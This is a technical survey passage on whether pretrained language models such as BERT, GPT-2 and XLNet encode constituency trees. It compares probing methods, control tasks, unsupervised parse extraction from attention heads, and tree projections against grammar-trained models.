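Dependency trees leave out many of the groupings in constituency trees. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of tree on the Penn Treebank. The constituency trees contained 97% of the groupings in the dependency trees, but the dependency trees contained only 54% of the groupings in the constituency trees.

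Predicting constituents from word vectors requires first expressing the tree as labels on words. Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing as Pretraining*, labeled each word with the lowest constituent that contains both it and the next word, and with the number of tree levels that contain both, recorded as the change from the previous word's count. In "the key to the cabinets opens the door", the second "the" and "cabinets" share four levels: the sentence, the subject, the prepositional phrase and "the cabinets". "Cabinets" and "opens" share only the sentence, so the label for "cabinets" is "S, down three". Another part of the label handles one-word constituents. The labels contain enough information to rebuild the whole tree.

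Vilares and colleagues predicted these labels with a single layer on top of models such as BERT. Their best F1 on the Penn Treebank was 93.5%, close to that of a dedicated parser. However, some of the set-ups they compared also retrained the underlying model, which can add syntax that the hidden states did not hold before. The 93.5% is therefore better evidence of how useful BERT is for parsing than of what it learned in pretraining.

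Arps and colleagues kept the models fixed and trained linear classifiers to predict a similar set of labels from the concatenated hidden states of each word and the next. The trees they rebuilt from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, had an F1 of 82.6%. The same method scored 51.4% on a BERT with intact word vectors but random weights in its transformer layers. These scores are stricter than unlabelled F1 because a constituent counts as correct only if its label is also right.

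### Did the probe learn the trees itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn from its own training labels. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so every "door" might be labelled an adverb. For dependency links, the task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. No language model can have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

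Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo. The table gives accuracies in per cent for simple probes and for probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
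| Dependency links | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their hidden states through a matrix. On parts of speech, the larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate but more than 20 points less selective. On dependency links, it learned random rules slightly better than real syntax. Probe accuracy can therefore be high even when the probe has ample capacity to memorise.

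Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

This objection applies less to the structural probe. A probe that worked by memorising words should have done well on word vectors without context, which identify each word very well, but the structural probe scored 26.8% on them, far below the tree that joins each word to the next. The 59.8% from the untrained recurrent layer is a better estimate of what the probe can achieve from word identity and order without any learned syntax.

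*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. A low control score therefore shows that a probe memorises badly, which isn't quite the same as showing that it reads syntax from the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measures how hard the task is to learn as well as the final accuracy, and it doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

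Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, and sometimes adapt them to the shortcut they most want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies reasoning rather than syntax in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, assigns random labels by position instead of by word because position alone predicted part of the answer. A similar control would suit the cfg3 grammars, where position probably explains much of the random network's accuracy near the root.

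### Does the probe rely on what words mean?

In ordinary text, meaning is often a good guide to syntax. Anyone who knows what doors and keys are can guess that "key" is the subject of "opens" without analysing the sentence. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this help by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a test set with invented words that had the right endings, which left the parse trees unchanged. "The old door opens" might become "the smeth brold glives". They trained probes on the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal sentences, then tested the probes on the nonsense sentences.

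Every model's score fell. One probe uses the same kind of linear map as the structural probe but is trained to predict the correct spanning tree instead of correct distances. With this probe, UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors and positions by 20.4 points.

The structural probe was scored on how well its predicted distances ranked word pairs in the same order as the true distances. The baseline was a tree made of the most common links for sentences of the same length, regardless of their words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037 in correlation, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a tree that joins each word to the next.

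These are large drops, but they don't measure how much of the original score came from semantics. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, the probes were trained only on normal words, so the failure may lie in the probes rather than the model. The reference trees are also a problem, because some attachments in English depend on meaning, as with "to the cabinets" in "the key opens the door to the cabinets". If the words were replaced with nonsense, even a linguist could not tell which tree the annotator had chosen for the original.

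Arps and colleagues made a milder change, replacing a third or two-thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with other real words that occur in the same grammatical context. This produced sentences such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". They made altered versions of both the training and test data, and report that all four of their models still did well. The models could still use what they had learned about these words' grammar in pretraining, if not the sense of the sentence. Together, the two studies suggest that probes use meaning when it is available, but that BERT-like models also encode a good deal of structure without it.

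### Controlled tests on larger models

An average over ordinary sentences can hide systematic mistakes, because most links in English are short and easy. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using sentences from the web. Mistral and Llama are left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences built on three patterns:

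- Prepositional phrases: "the mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Centre embedding: "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching: "the cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They tested the structural probe and the polar probe, which extends it by also using the angle between word vectors to predict the type and direction of each link.

Distance in the string had the strongest effect. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a separation of three words cut accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The centre-embedded sentences show the same bias. In the example above, "fox" and "protects" are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine positions apart. The probe did best on the innermost pair, even though it is the most deeply nested and people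 find such sentences very hard to follow.

In the web sentences, accuracy also fell for links further from the root. By ten steps from the root, the probe was no better than distances between the raw hidden states, which involve no trained map. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, but Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy on this pair still fell as the number of clauses around it grew.

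In sentences with even one prepositional phrase after the subject, such as "the mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. The mistake was more common when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, and when the verb had the wrong form. BERT-large did somewhat better on these sentences than the left-to-right models.

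The probes were still far more accurate overall than a word-order baseline, and they beat the raw distances in most tests. They were also largely unaffected by how predictable each word was to the model. This is compatible with the nonsense-word results, because an unexpected real word still has a meaning and usual grammar that an invented word lacks.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the errors. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, so the probe may become biased toward short links. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover, or they may encode the wrong structure.

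The structural probe's design poses a further difficulty for left-to-right models. In "the old door opens", "the" and "old" are two steps apart in the parse tree, but in "the old complain" they are one step apart, because "old" is the noun. A left-to-right model gives "the" and "old" the same hidden states in both sentences, since it computes them before it reaches the next word. The probe must therefore assign the same distance in both, and at least one will be wrong. The model may well compute the right structure one word later, but the probe cannot revise the earlier distance. BERT doesn't have this problem, because its hidden states reflect the whole sentence. Lower scores for left-to-right models are therefore partly due to the probe, and are weak evidence that such models encode less syntax.

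Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B both date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Graichen and colleagues found that larger models generally do better on behavioural tests of grammar, but these experiments don't establish whether larger models' trees are also easier to read with a linear probe.

### Small structures and large ones

If models build trees step by step, small phrases might become readable in earlier layers than the clause that contains them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this with a structural probe for each layer, which takes as input a weighted average of the hidden states up to that layer. It scores small structures (phrases such as the subject or object) separately from the large structure (the main verb and the words that depend directly on it).

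For each structure, the study calculates an expected layer, which is the average of the layers at which the probe's score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. For example, suppose UUAS for subject phrases rises from 40% at the bottom of the network to 60% at layer 1 and 80% at layer 2, then stops improving. Half the gain comes at layer 1 and half at layer 2, so the expected layer is 1.5.

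In both sizes of BERT, the phrases had lower expected layers than the main clause, which fits bottom-up construction. In GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, so small and large structures seemed to form in parallel. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and their reference trees came from an automatic parser. All the sentences were single clauses, so the study doesn't show what happens with deeper nesting.

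*Derivational Probing* also proposes that there is a best time to form the main clause. In sentences where BERT-base preferred the wrong verb form, the main clause tended to become readable too early, while in BERT-large's errors it tended to become readable too late. This is thin evidence for a general rule about timing, because the two models differed in direction and BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs and BERT-large on 17.

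The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 matters more for the comparison with synthetic grammars, because GPT-2 did not show the bottom-up order that Allen-Zhu and Li found in models with the same architecture. The test sentences may have been too shallow to show it, since a single English clause has fewer levels of structure than cfg3.

### Why the scores are not on one scale

The probe accuracies for grammar-trained models look much better than those for pretrained models, but the probes have different tasks and read different information:

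| | Allen-Zhu and Li, cfg3f | Hewitt and Manning, Penn Treebank | Arps and colleagues, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | each token's nonterminal at five levels | steps between every two words | what neighbouring words share in the tree |
| Reads | hidden states of the whole string | hidden states of the two words | hidden states of the two words |
| Trained model | 86–100% (GPT) | 82.5% (BERT-large) | 82.6% (RoBERTa) |
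| Untrained network | 45–71% | 59.8% | 51.4% |

The cfg3f probe avoids the difficulty with "the old complain" because it can read tokens after the one it is labelling. It also chooses among only three symbols at each level, whereas the structural probe predicts a numerical distance. Experimenters can sample as many labelled cfg3f strings as needed, while the Penn Treebank has a limited number of sentences, and its trees reflect the annotators' conventions.

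The scores aren't on a common scale, even after correcting for the untrained network. Training GPT on cfg3f removes 90% of the untrained network's errors at level 4 but only 55% at level 2. The corresponding figure for BERT-large under the structural probe is 56%. The similarity of the last two figures doesn't show that BERT represents English about as well as GPT represents the top of cfg3f, because an error means something different in each case.

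On cfg3f, GPT's accuracy fell towards the root, whereas in English the structural probe did worse on links far from the root. Both results may be related to length, since constituents near the root of a cfg3f tree are very long, and the structural probe misses long links most often.

A fairer comparison would use the same probe on both kinds of model. The structural probe can't be applied directly to cfg3, whose strings have no dependency links, but the labels that Vilares and colleagues used would work on any constituency tree. The grammar-trained models might score lower with these labels. A sequence such as "3 3" could sometimes be either a complete constituent or an unfinished one. In those cases, a left-to-right model's hidden states at the two tokens can't distinguish the two possibilities, so a probe that reads only those states would sometimes have to guess.

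## Can trees be extracted without training a probe?

Several methods build trees from a pretrained model's attention or hidden states without fitting a probe to annotated trees. On the Penn Treebank, their unlabelled F1 is mostly between 30% and 50%, while a right-branching tree, which needs no model, gets 39%. The methods still find many short phrases that the right-branching tree misses, a difference not reflected in F1, and they do far better than trivial trees in languages such as German. However, some of the higher scores depend a good deal on indirect use of annotated trees or on the experimenter's knowledge of English.

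### Splitting a sentence where neighbouring words differ

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, noticed that words in the same phrase often have similar attention weights, and they built a parser on that observation. For each gap between neighbouring words, the parser computes a syntactic distance:

```
d_i = f( g(w_i), g(w_{i+1}) )
```

Here g(w) is either the word's hidden state at some layer or its attention weights, taken from a single head or averaged over all the heads in a layer. The function f is a standard measure of the distance between two vectors. The parser splits the sentence between the two adjacent words with the largest distance, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

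Suppose the distances in "the key opens the door" are:

```
the  –0.2–  key  –0.6–  opens  –0.5–  the  –0.1–  door
```

The largest distance is 0.6, so the first split separates "the key" from "opens the door". Within "opens the door", the larger distance is 0.5, so "opens" splits off and "the door" stays together, which gives the correct tree.

If the two middle distances were swapped, the first split would come after "opens". The parser would then group "the key opens" as a unit and miss the verb phrase "opens the door". This tree has three of the four correct constituents. So does the right-branching tree, which has the verb phrase but misses "the key". Both trees have an F1 of 75% but make opposite mistakes, which is roughly what happens on real sentences.

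Kim and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 model that learns to predict words in shuffled orders. F1 on the Penn Treebank ranged from 32.4% for BERT-base to 40.1% for XLNet-base. An XLNet with random weights scored about 20%, barely above the 18.1% for random trees, so pretraining helps. But only XLNet-base beat the right-branching tree, which scored 39.4%, and it did so by 0.7 points.

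Seven of the eight models did best with attention weights rather than hidden states, but the hidden states don't necessarily hold less of the tree. When Kim and colleagues trained a linear layer on annotated trees to compute the distances from XLNet-base's hidden states, F1 rose to 65.1% at the best layer. The same method scored 41.2% on a network with random weights, which is higher than any pretrained model scored without a trained layer. Training on annotated trees can evidently account for much of a score, which is the reason for trying to extract trees without it.

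### Adding a preference for right-branching trees

English trees lean to the right, and an experimenter can build that fact into the parser. Kim and colleagues did so openly, to see what it would change. They added an amount to every distance that shrinks steadily from the first gap to the last:

```
new d_i = d_i + λ · average(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))
```

The sentence has m gaps, and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 1.5, the value they used, the preference repairs the faulty version of the example:

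| Gap | Distance | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, key | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| key, opens | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.850 |
| opens, the | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.775 |
| the, door | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |

The largest total is now between "key" and "opens", so the parser recovers the verb phrase.

On the Penn Treebank, the preference raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, depending on the model, and took XLNet-base to 48.3%. That model gained most on long constituents. The share of verb phrases it found rose from 26% to 50%, and the share of subordinate clauses from 35% to 62%. The share of prepositional phrases also rose, from 38% to 58%, while the share of noun phrases fell from 56% to 53%. The extra eight points are therefore evidence about English, and about what the model's distances lack, rather than about structure in the model. Earlier grammar-induction systems often had a similar preference hidden in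 the procedure that turned distances into trees, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

### Choosing which heads to read

BERT-base has 144 attention heads, and most yield bad trees. Kim and colleagues trained nothing, but they needed annotated trees from the Penn Treebank's validation set to pick the layer, head and distance measure for each model.

The follow-up relied on this step more heavily. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the splitting rule, which looks only at the two words on either side of a gap, with a cost for every stretch of words:

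```
cost(i, j) = c(i, j) + min over k of [ cost(i, k) + cost(k+1, j) ]
```

In one version, c(i, j) is the average distance between the attention weights of all pairs of words from i to j. A single word scores zero. In "opens the door", the method groups either "opens the" or "the door", whichever has the lower score. The recurrence fills in a table from short stretches to long ones, much like the dynamic-programming parser described earlier, but with numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

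Kim, Li and Lee also combined heads. They ranked the heads by F1 on the validation trees, parsed each sentence with each of the best 20 or so, converted the resulting trees back into distances, and built a final tree from the average distances. This raised the best English F1 for the same kinds of model to 46.4%.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, ranked heads without annotated trees. Using only raw sentences, they scored each head by the best tree it could build, with lower scores being better. If the score used only the distances between words' attention weights, a head that gives every word the same weights would rank first, because all its distances are zero. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance between the two sides of each split, which rewards heads whose phrases differ from one another. That change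 alone would favour heads in which every word attends only to itself, so they balanced the two tendencies by giving longer stretches of words more weight in the total. To decide how many heads to combine, they looked for the point in the ranking where the score rises most sharply.

Their comparison across the same eight models shows how much the annotated trees had contributed:

| Parser | Annotated trees used to choose heads? | Average F1 | Best model |
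|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting at the largest distance, best head or layer | yes | 36.3 | 39.0 |
| Lowest-cost tree, best head or layer | yes | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Lowest-cost tree, best 20 heads | yes | 43.3 | 46.4 |
| Lowest-cost tree, top 30 heads by unadjusted cost | no | 28.8 | 38.4 |
| Lowest-cost tree, heads by adjusted ranking | no | 36.9 | 42.7 |

The combined parser's score fell by 14.5 points without the validation trees, and the adjusted ranking recovered about eight of those points. Even then, only three of the eight models scored higher than the right-branching tree.

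Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, found an even larger effect with BERT-base. Their parser splits a stretch of words where the two sides attend to each other least. F1 rose from 39.6% when they averaged all 144 heads to 50.9% when they averaged only three that stood out on the validation trees. They also report that a single annotated tree is enough to choose the heads well.

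The three heads do have attention patterns that match constituents well, and the extra 11 points didn't come from the annotated trees used to choose them. There are about 490,000 ways to choose three heads out of 144, so the choice conveys less than 19 bits of information, far too little to teach a parser English grammar. But because the heads were selected using annotated trees, their score doesn't show that constituency is the main pattern in BERT's attention, and the 39.6% suggests that it isn't.

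Dedicated grammar-induction systems, which learn to parse from raw sentences, have the same weakness. The strongest in these comparisons, the compound PCFG of 2019, is a grammar whose rule probabilities come from a neural network. It reached 55.2%, also using validation trees to choose its settings. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes a system that uses annotated trees only for the final evaluation. It reports that the system's measure of valid parses on new text ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 across training runs that differed only in their random seed, which suggests how much can go wrong without annotated trees.

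### The same heads in other languages

Results outside English are better evidence that the methods extract real structure, because right-branching trees do badly there. In Kim, Li and Lee's evaluation, the right-branching tree scores 14.7% in German. They used XLM-R, a model pretrained on about 100 languages, and parsed German with heads chosen using only English trees. F1 was 42.2%, the same as with heads chosen using German trees. In French, heads chosen using English trees reached an F1 of 46.2%, against 26.4% for the right-branching tree. Most of the best heads responded to several languages, and a few were important for all nine languages tested.

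Li and colleagues also did without the English trees, ranking heads on raw English sentences instead. With this ranking, XLM-R scored 35.5% on German, where none of their trivial trees scored above 15.2%. Neither a preference for right-branching trees nor a lucky choice of heads can explain that gap.

### Measuring how much one word affects another

Perturbed masking uses changes in the model's internal predictions, so there are no attention heads to choose. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measure how much "opens" affects "key" by first hiding "key" from BERT and storing the vector that BERT computes in its place. They then hide "opens" as well and compute the vector for "key" again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "opens" on "key". Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of impacts. A 20-word sentence takes 210 runs of the model,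 20 with one word hidden and 190 with two.

To build a constituency tree, the parser splits the sentence where the average impact within each part is high and the average impact between the parts is low, then repeats the step on each part. On the Penn Treebank this gave an F1 of 42.1%, against 39.8% for the right-branching tree. (The baseline is slightly higher here because Wu and colleagues computed F1 over the whole test set instead of averaging it over sentences.) Their splitting rule mildly favors right-branching trees, and removing this preference lowered F1 by 0.9 points, leaving the parser 1.4 points above the baseline.

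The dependency trees were more convincing. On 1,000 English sentences from a Universal Dependencies treebank, perturbed masking reached a UUAS of 52.1%, compared with 39.9% for a tree that joins each word to the next. When the direction of each link also had to be right, the gap narrowed, with scores of 41.7% and 35.0%. Both methods were given the root word. Some of the errors may reflect different annotation conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", perturbed masking makes "on" the head of its phrase, while the annotators chose "Sunday". Wu and colleagues point out that another annotation scheme also makes "on" the head.

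### Which constituents the methods find

The table gives F1 and the percentage of each type of constituent that the parsers found:

| Parser | F1 | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 39.4 | 24 | 42 | 71 | 68 |
| Kim and colleagues, XLNet-base | 40.1 | 56 | 38 | 26 | 35 |
| The same, with right-branching preference | 48.3 | 53 | 58 | 50 | 62 |
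| Li and colleagues, XLNet-base, no annotated trees | 42.7 | 58 | 46 | 31 | 45 |
| Wu and colleagues, BERT-base | 42.1 | 45 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Zeng and Xiong, BERT-base, three heads | 50.9 | 66 | 79 | 33 | 60 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 74 | 68 | 41 | 56 |

XLNet-base and the right-branching tree have nearly the same F1, but XLNet-base finds more than twice as many noun phrases and barely a third as many verb phrases. It also finds 68% of adverb phrases, compared with 38% for the right-branching tree and 52% for the compound PCFG. The pretrained models are good at finding short phrases but weak on the large ones that make up a sentence's main structure.

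This is weak evidence of a limit on what transformers learn. The compound PCFG was designed for parsing, and it also falls well short of the right-branching tree on verb phrases. An English verb phrase usually runs to the end of its clause, so the right-branching tree matches many of them by accident. The linear layer that Kim and colleagues trained found 67% of verb phrases in XLNet-base's hidden states, so simple distances between neighbouring words miss some large constituents that can be recovered from those states.

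Li and colleagues also compared the grammar implied by their parser's trees with the treebank's grammar. They trained a neural PCFG on sentences together with the parser's trees. These trees had no labels, so the PCFG learned its own categories, which Li and colleagues matched to the treebank's labels by overlap. For comparison, they trained the same kind of PCFG on the annotators' trees, also without labels.

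The invented word categories matched the treebank's parts of speech for 62% to 68% of words, depending on the model, and for 66% when the grammar was trained on the annotators' trees. This match is weak evidence of how close the induced trees are to the annotators', because the annotators' trees led to word categories no better than those from the best induced trees. Only 22% to 27% of the rules were correct, compared with 46% for the grammar trained on the annotators' trees. This suggests that the trees from these models imply a rather different grammar of phrases from the annotators', even though the words fall into similar classes.

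### Does the model compute like a tree?

The methods above look for a tree in the relations between words. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tests how closely a transformer's whole computation resembles one that builds a sentence from the bottom up.

In a strict bottom-up computation, the vector for "the door" depends only on those two words, but in a transformer it can also depend on the rest of the sentence. Murty and colleagues therefore compute the vectors for a stretch of words twice, once normally and once with attention to the rest of the sentence blocked. If the two results are close, the model treats the stretch much as a bottom-up computation would. They do this for every stretch, then find the binary tree whose constituents have the smallest total difference. This tree is the model's tree projection.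 They prove that the smallest total sets an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the transformer. The tree score is the difference between this total and the average for random trees, so a model that ignores context everywhere scores zero.

They followed eight small encoders through training on three tasks. In COGS, a context-free grammar generates English sentences, and the model translates each one into a logical formula. In M-PCFGSET, the model carries out nested instructions, such as reversing or copying a list. GeoQuery pairs questions about American geography with database queries. The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight encoders. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, where the true trees are known, the tree projections also became steadily more similar to them.

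On M-PCFGSET, the projections matched the true trees better than a probe trained on those trees did. The probe's accuracy also levelled off early in training on both tasks, while the projections kept improving. A probe may therefore recover the tree long before the model's computation follows it closely. On COGS and GeoQuery, accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts correlated more strongly with the scores than with accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

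Annotated trees had some influence here too. The method can leave attention unblocked in the lower layers, and Murty and colleagues started blocking at the layer that produced the trees closest to the annotated ones. This choice probably raised the F1 scores, but it doesn't readily explain why the match improved during training.

### Testing the methods where the tree is known

Of these methods, tree projections have come closest to being tested on grammar-trained models. The encoders trained on COGS and M-PCFGSET do not quite count as grammar-trained, because they learned from formulas and answers as well as strings. A COGS formula records who did what to whom, which gives the encoder a strong hint about the sentence's structure.

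Murty and colleagues also trained encoders on COGS sentences by masked-word prediction alone, which does fit the definition. The projections of these encoders never moved towards the true trees. Across COGS and GeoQuery, only two or three of the five encoders trained this way became more tree-like (the paper's text and a caption disagree on the number). Murty and colleagues suggest that the encoders had too little data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained DeBERTa by the same kind of prediction on much harder strings, and their probe recovered the lower levels of the tree almost perfectly. The two studies differ in training data, grammars and methods of measurement, so it's unclear whether the COGS encoders lacked trees or the projections failed to detect them.

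The papers that introduced the other methods tested them on pretrained models and treebanks of natural text. The cfg3 grammars would be useful for calibrating these methods, because probing has already shown that the tree is in the hidden states. The scores would need some adjustment, because the methods split every constituent in two, whereas a cfg3f constituent has about 2.5 parts on average. Even a parser that made no avoidable mistakes would have an F1 of only about 80%.

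An attention-based parser would give every string of a given length the same tree if applied to Allen-Zhu and Li's GPT_uni, because that model's attention weights don't depend on the string. Yet the probe reads the true tree from GPT_uni's hidden states, so a low score from an attention-based method doesn't prove that a model lacks a tree.

GPT_rel would be more informative, because it is unclear whether its bias towards constituent ends is strong enough to determine where the largest gap falls. If the parser scored close to 80% on cfg3f, its 40% on English would point to a real difference between the models or to a mismatch with the annotators' trees. If it failed on cfg3f, the 40% would be weak evidence of how much structure a pretrained model holds.

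Such a test would also help with current language models, most of which process text from left to right. The pretrained models in these comparisons date from 2018 and 2019, and the left-to-right ones were the hardest to extract parses from without annotated trees. With Li and colleagues' ranking, the two GPT-2 models scored 27.2% and 29.1%, compared with 38.5% and 39.8% when annotated trees guided the choice of heads. These models attend only to earlier words, so neighbouring words' attention weights cover different sets of words, and perturbed masking would lose half its table.

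*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) instead trained a structural probe on a larger left-to-right model, Llama-3-8B, using ordinary English. It then applied the probe to garbled-looking strings that the model can still interpret. The paper offers an example tree as evidence that the model finds syntax in them. But the probe had learned from annotated English trees and would return a tree for any string.

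## Do attention heads in pretrained models link constituent boundaries?

Many attention heads in pretrained models link a word to the word it depends on. There is much less evidence for heads that link the ends of constituents, as heads in Allen-Zhu and Li's grammar-trained models do, and it comes mainly from translation systems. The two kinds of head are also hard to tell apart in English, because English phrases often end in their most important word, and then a dependency link and a boundary link join the same two tokens.

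### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base as a simple parser. For each word in a set of Penn Treebank sentences, they found the other word that got the most attention from a given head and counted how often the two words stood in a given relation, such as verb and object. A head could do well just by attending a fixed number of words away, so they compared each head with the best fixed offset for each relation, such as always choosing the word two positions to the left.

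Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran much the same test on BERT-large and RoBERTa. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ran it on translation models, where they studied the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, then that of the best fixed offset, in per cent:

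| Relation | Clark and colleagues, BERT-base | Htut and colleagues, BERT-large | Voita and colleagues, English–Russian encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 / 51.7 | 96.3 / 56.7 | – |
| Verb and object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 52 / 46 |

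The best object heads are right about twice as often as the best offset. Adjectives usually come just before their nouns, so the offset does well there and the heads add only 5 to 10 points. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "door key", BERT-base's best head beats the offset by only 0.2 points.

Choosing the best head for each relation requires annotated trees and could inflate the scores, but not by enough to explain gaps of 40 points. Htut and colleagues used the same method to choose among the 384 heads of a BERT-large with random weights, and the best head found objects only 12.9% of the time.

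No single head does well on every relation. The best head in BERT-base picks the correct related word for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's attention. Even with the root given, the best trees were only slightly better than a right-branching tree. Links between clauses were especially weak. The best head in BERT-large linked an adverbial clause to the word it modifies only 26.6% of the time, compared with 10.2% for always choosing the word at a fixed offset.

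The heads are much more informative together than individually. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier that weights the heads differently for each pair of words, and it found the correct head word for 77% of words. Not all of that accuracy comes from BERT's attention, because the classifier learned from annotated trees and was also given word vectors. But it did substantially better than the same classifier on a network with random transformer weights.

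### The two kinds of head on one sentence

The sentence "the key that the guard lost opens the door" shows how dependency links and boundary links differ. Joining two neighbouring parts at a time builds its constituency tree from nine words in eight steps. Each part has a main word, on which its other words depend directly or indirectly. At each step, the dependency link connects the main words of the two parts, and the boundary link connects their last words.

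The table gives each link from the later word to the earlier one, the only direction possible in a left-to-right model. It counts single words as parts:

| Parts joined | Dependency head | Boundary-linking head | Same link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the + key | key → the | key → the | yes |
| the + guard | guard → the | guard → the | yes |
| the guard + lost | lost → guard | lost → guard | yes |
| that + the guard lost | lost → that | lost → that | yes |
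| the key + that the guard lost | lost → key | lost → key | yes |
| the + door | door → the | door → the | yes |
| opens + the door | door → opens | door → opens | yes |
| the key that the guard lost + opens the door | opens → key | door → lost | no |

Seven of the eight links are the same, because the two parts that each one joins both end in their main word. The links differ only where the subject meets the verb phrase. The subject's main word is "key" but its last word is "lost", and the verb phrase's main word is "opens" but its last word is "door". If the sentence continued with "to the cellar", the object would no longer end in its main word either. The dependency link would still join "door" to "opens", while the boundary link would join "cellar" to "opens".

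Each real head usually follows only some of the links in the table. The grammar-trained models also favour links that help determine which symbol can come next. At "opens", such a link would go back to "lost", where the subject ends, while an attention head that tracks subject dependencies would go back five positions to "key".

Clark and colleagues found that, for nearly every relation they tested, BERT's best head attends from the dependent word to its main word. A left-to-right model can't do this when the main word comes later. In "the key", for example, BERT's head attends from "the" forward to "key", but a left-to-right model would have to link "key" back to "the". This is possible in principle, because Voita and colleagues found heads for both directions. In their model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head for finding the subject from the verb was right 77% of the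 time, compared with 70% for finding the verb from the subject.

### Heads that attend within phrases

Among these studies of natural text, *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) reports the pattern closest to boundary attention. Mareček and Rosa examined attention in the encoders of systems that translate between English, French and German. In about two-thirds of the heads, runs of neighbouring words all attended to the same token. They called this pattern a balustrade because the runs look like the upright posts of a staircase railing on a plot of the attention weights.

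Many runs matched phrases, such as a noun with its determiner or a clause between two commas. In the longer runs, the token that all the words attended to was often a punctuation mark or a conjunction. For example, in "the guard lost the key, so the door stayed shut", every word of the first clause might attend to the comma. Together, heads with short runs and heads with long runs could mark small phrases nested inside larger ones.

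This resembles one part of the pattern in grammar-trained models, where many tokens attend to constituent ends. However, the balustrade pattern is the same for every word in a phrase, whereas attention in the grammar-trained models is stronger when the attending token is also a constituent end. Mareček and Rosa didn't measure that difference. They described the pattern from a sample of ten sentences per language pair, then checked it on the full set of 1,000 by turning the runs into trees.

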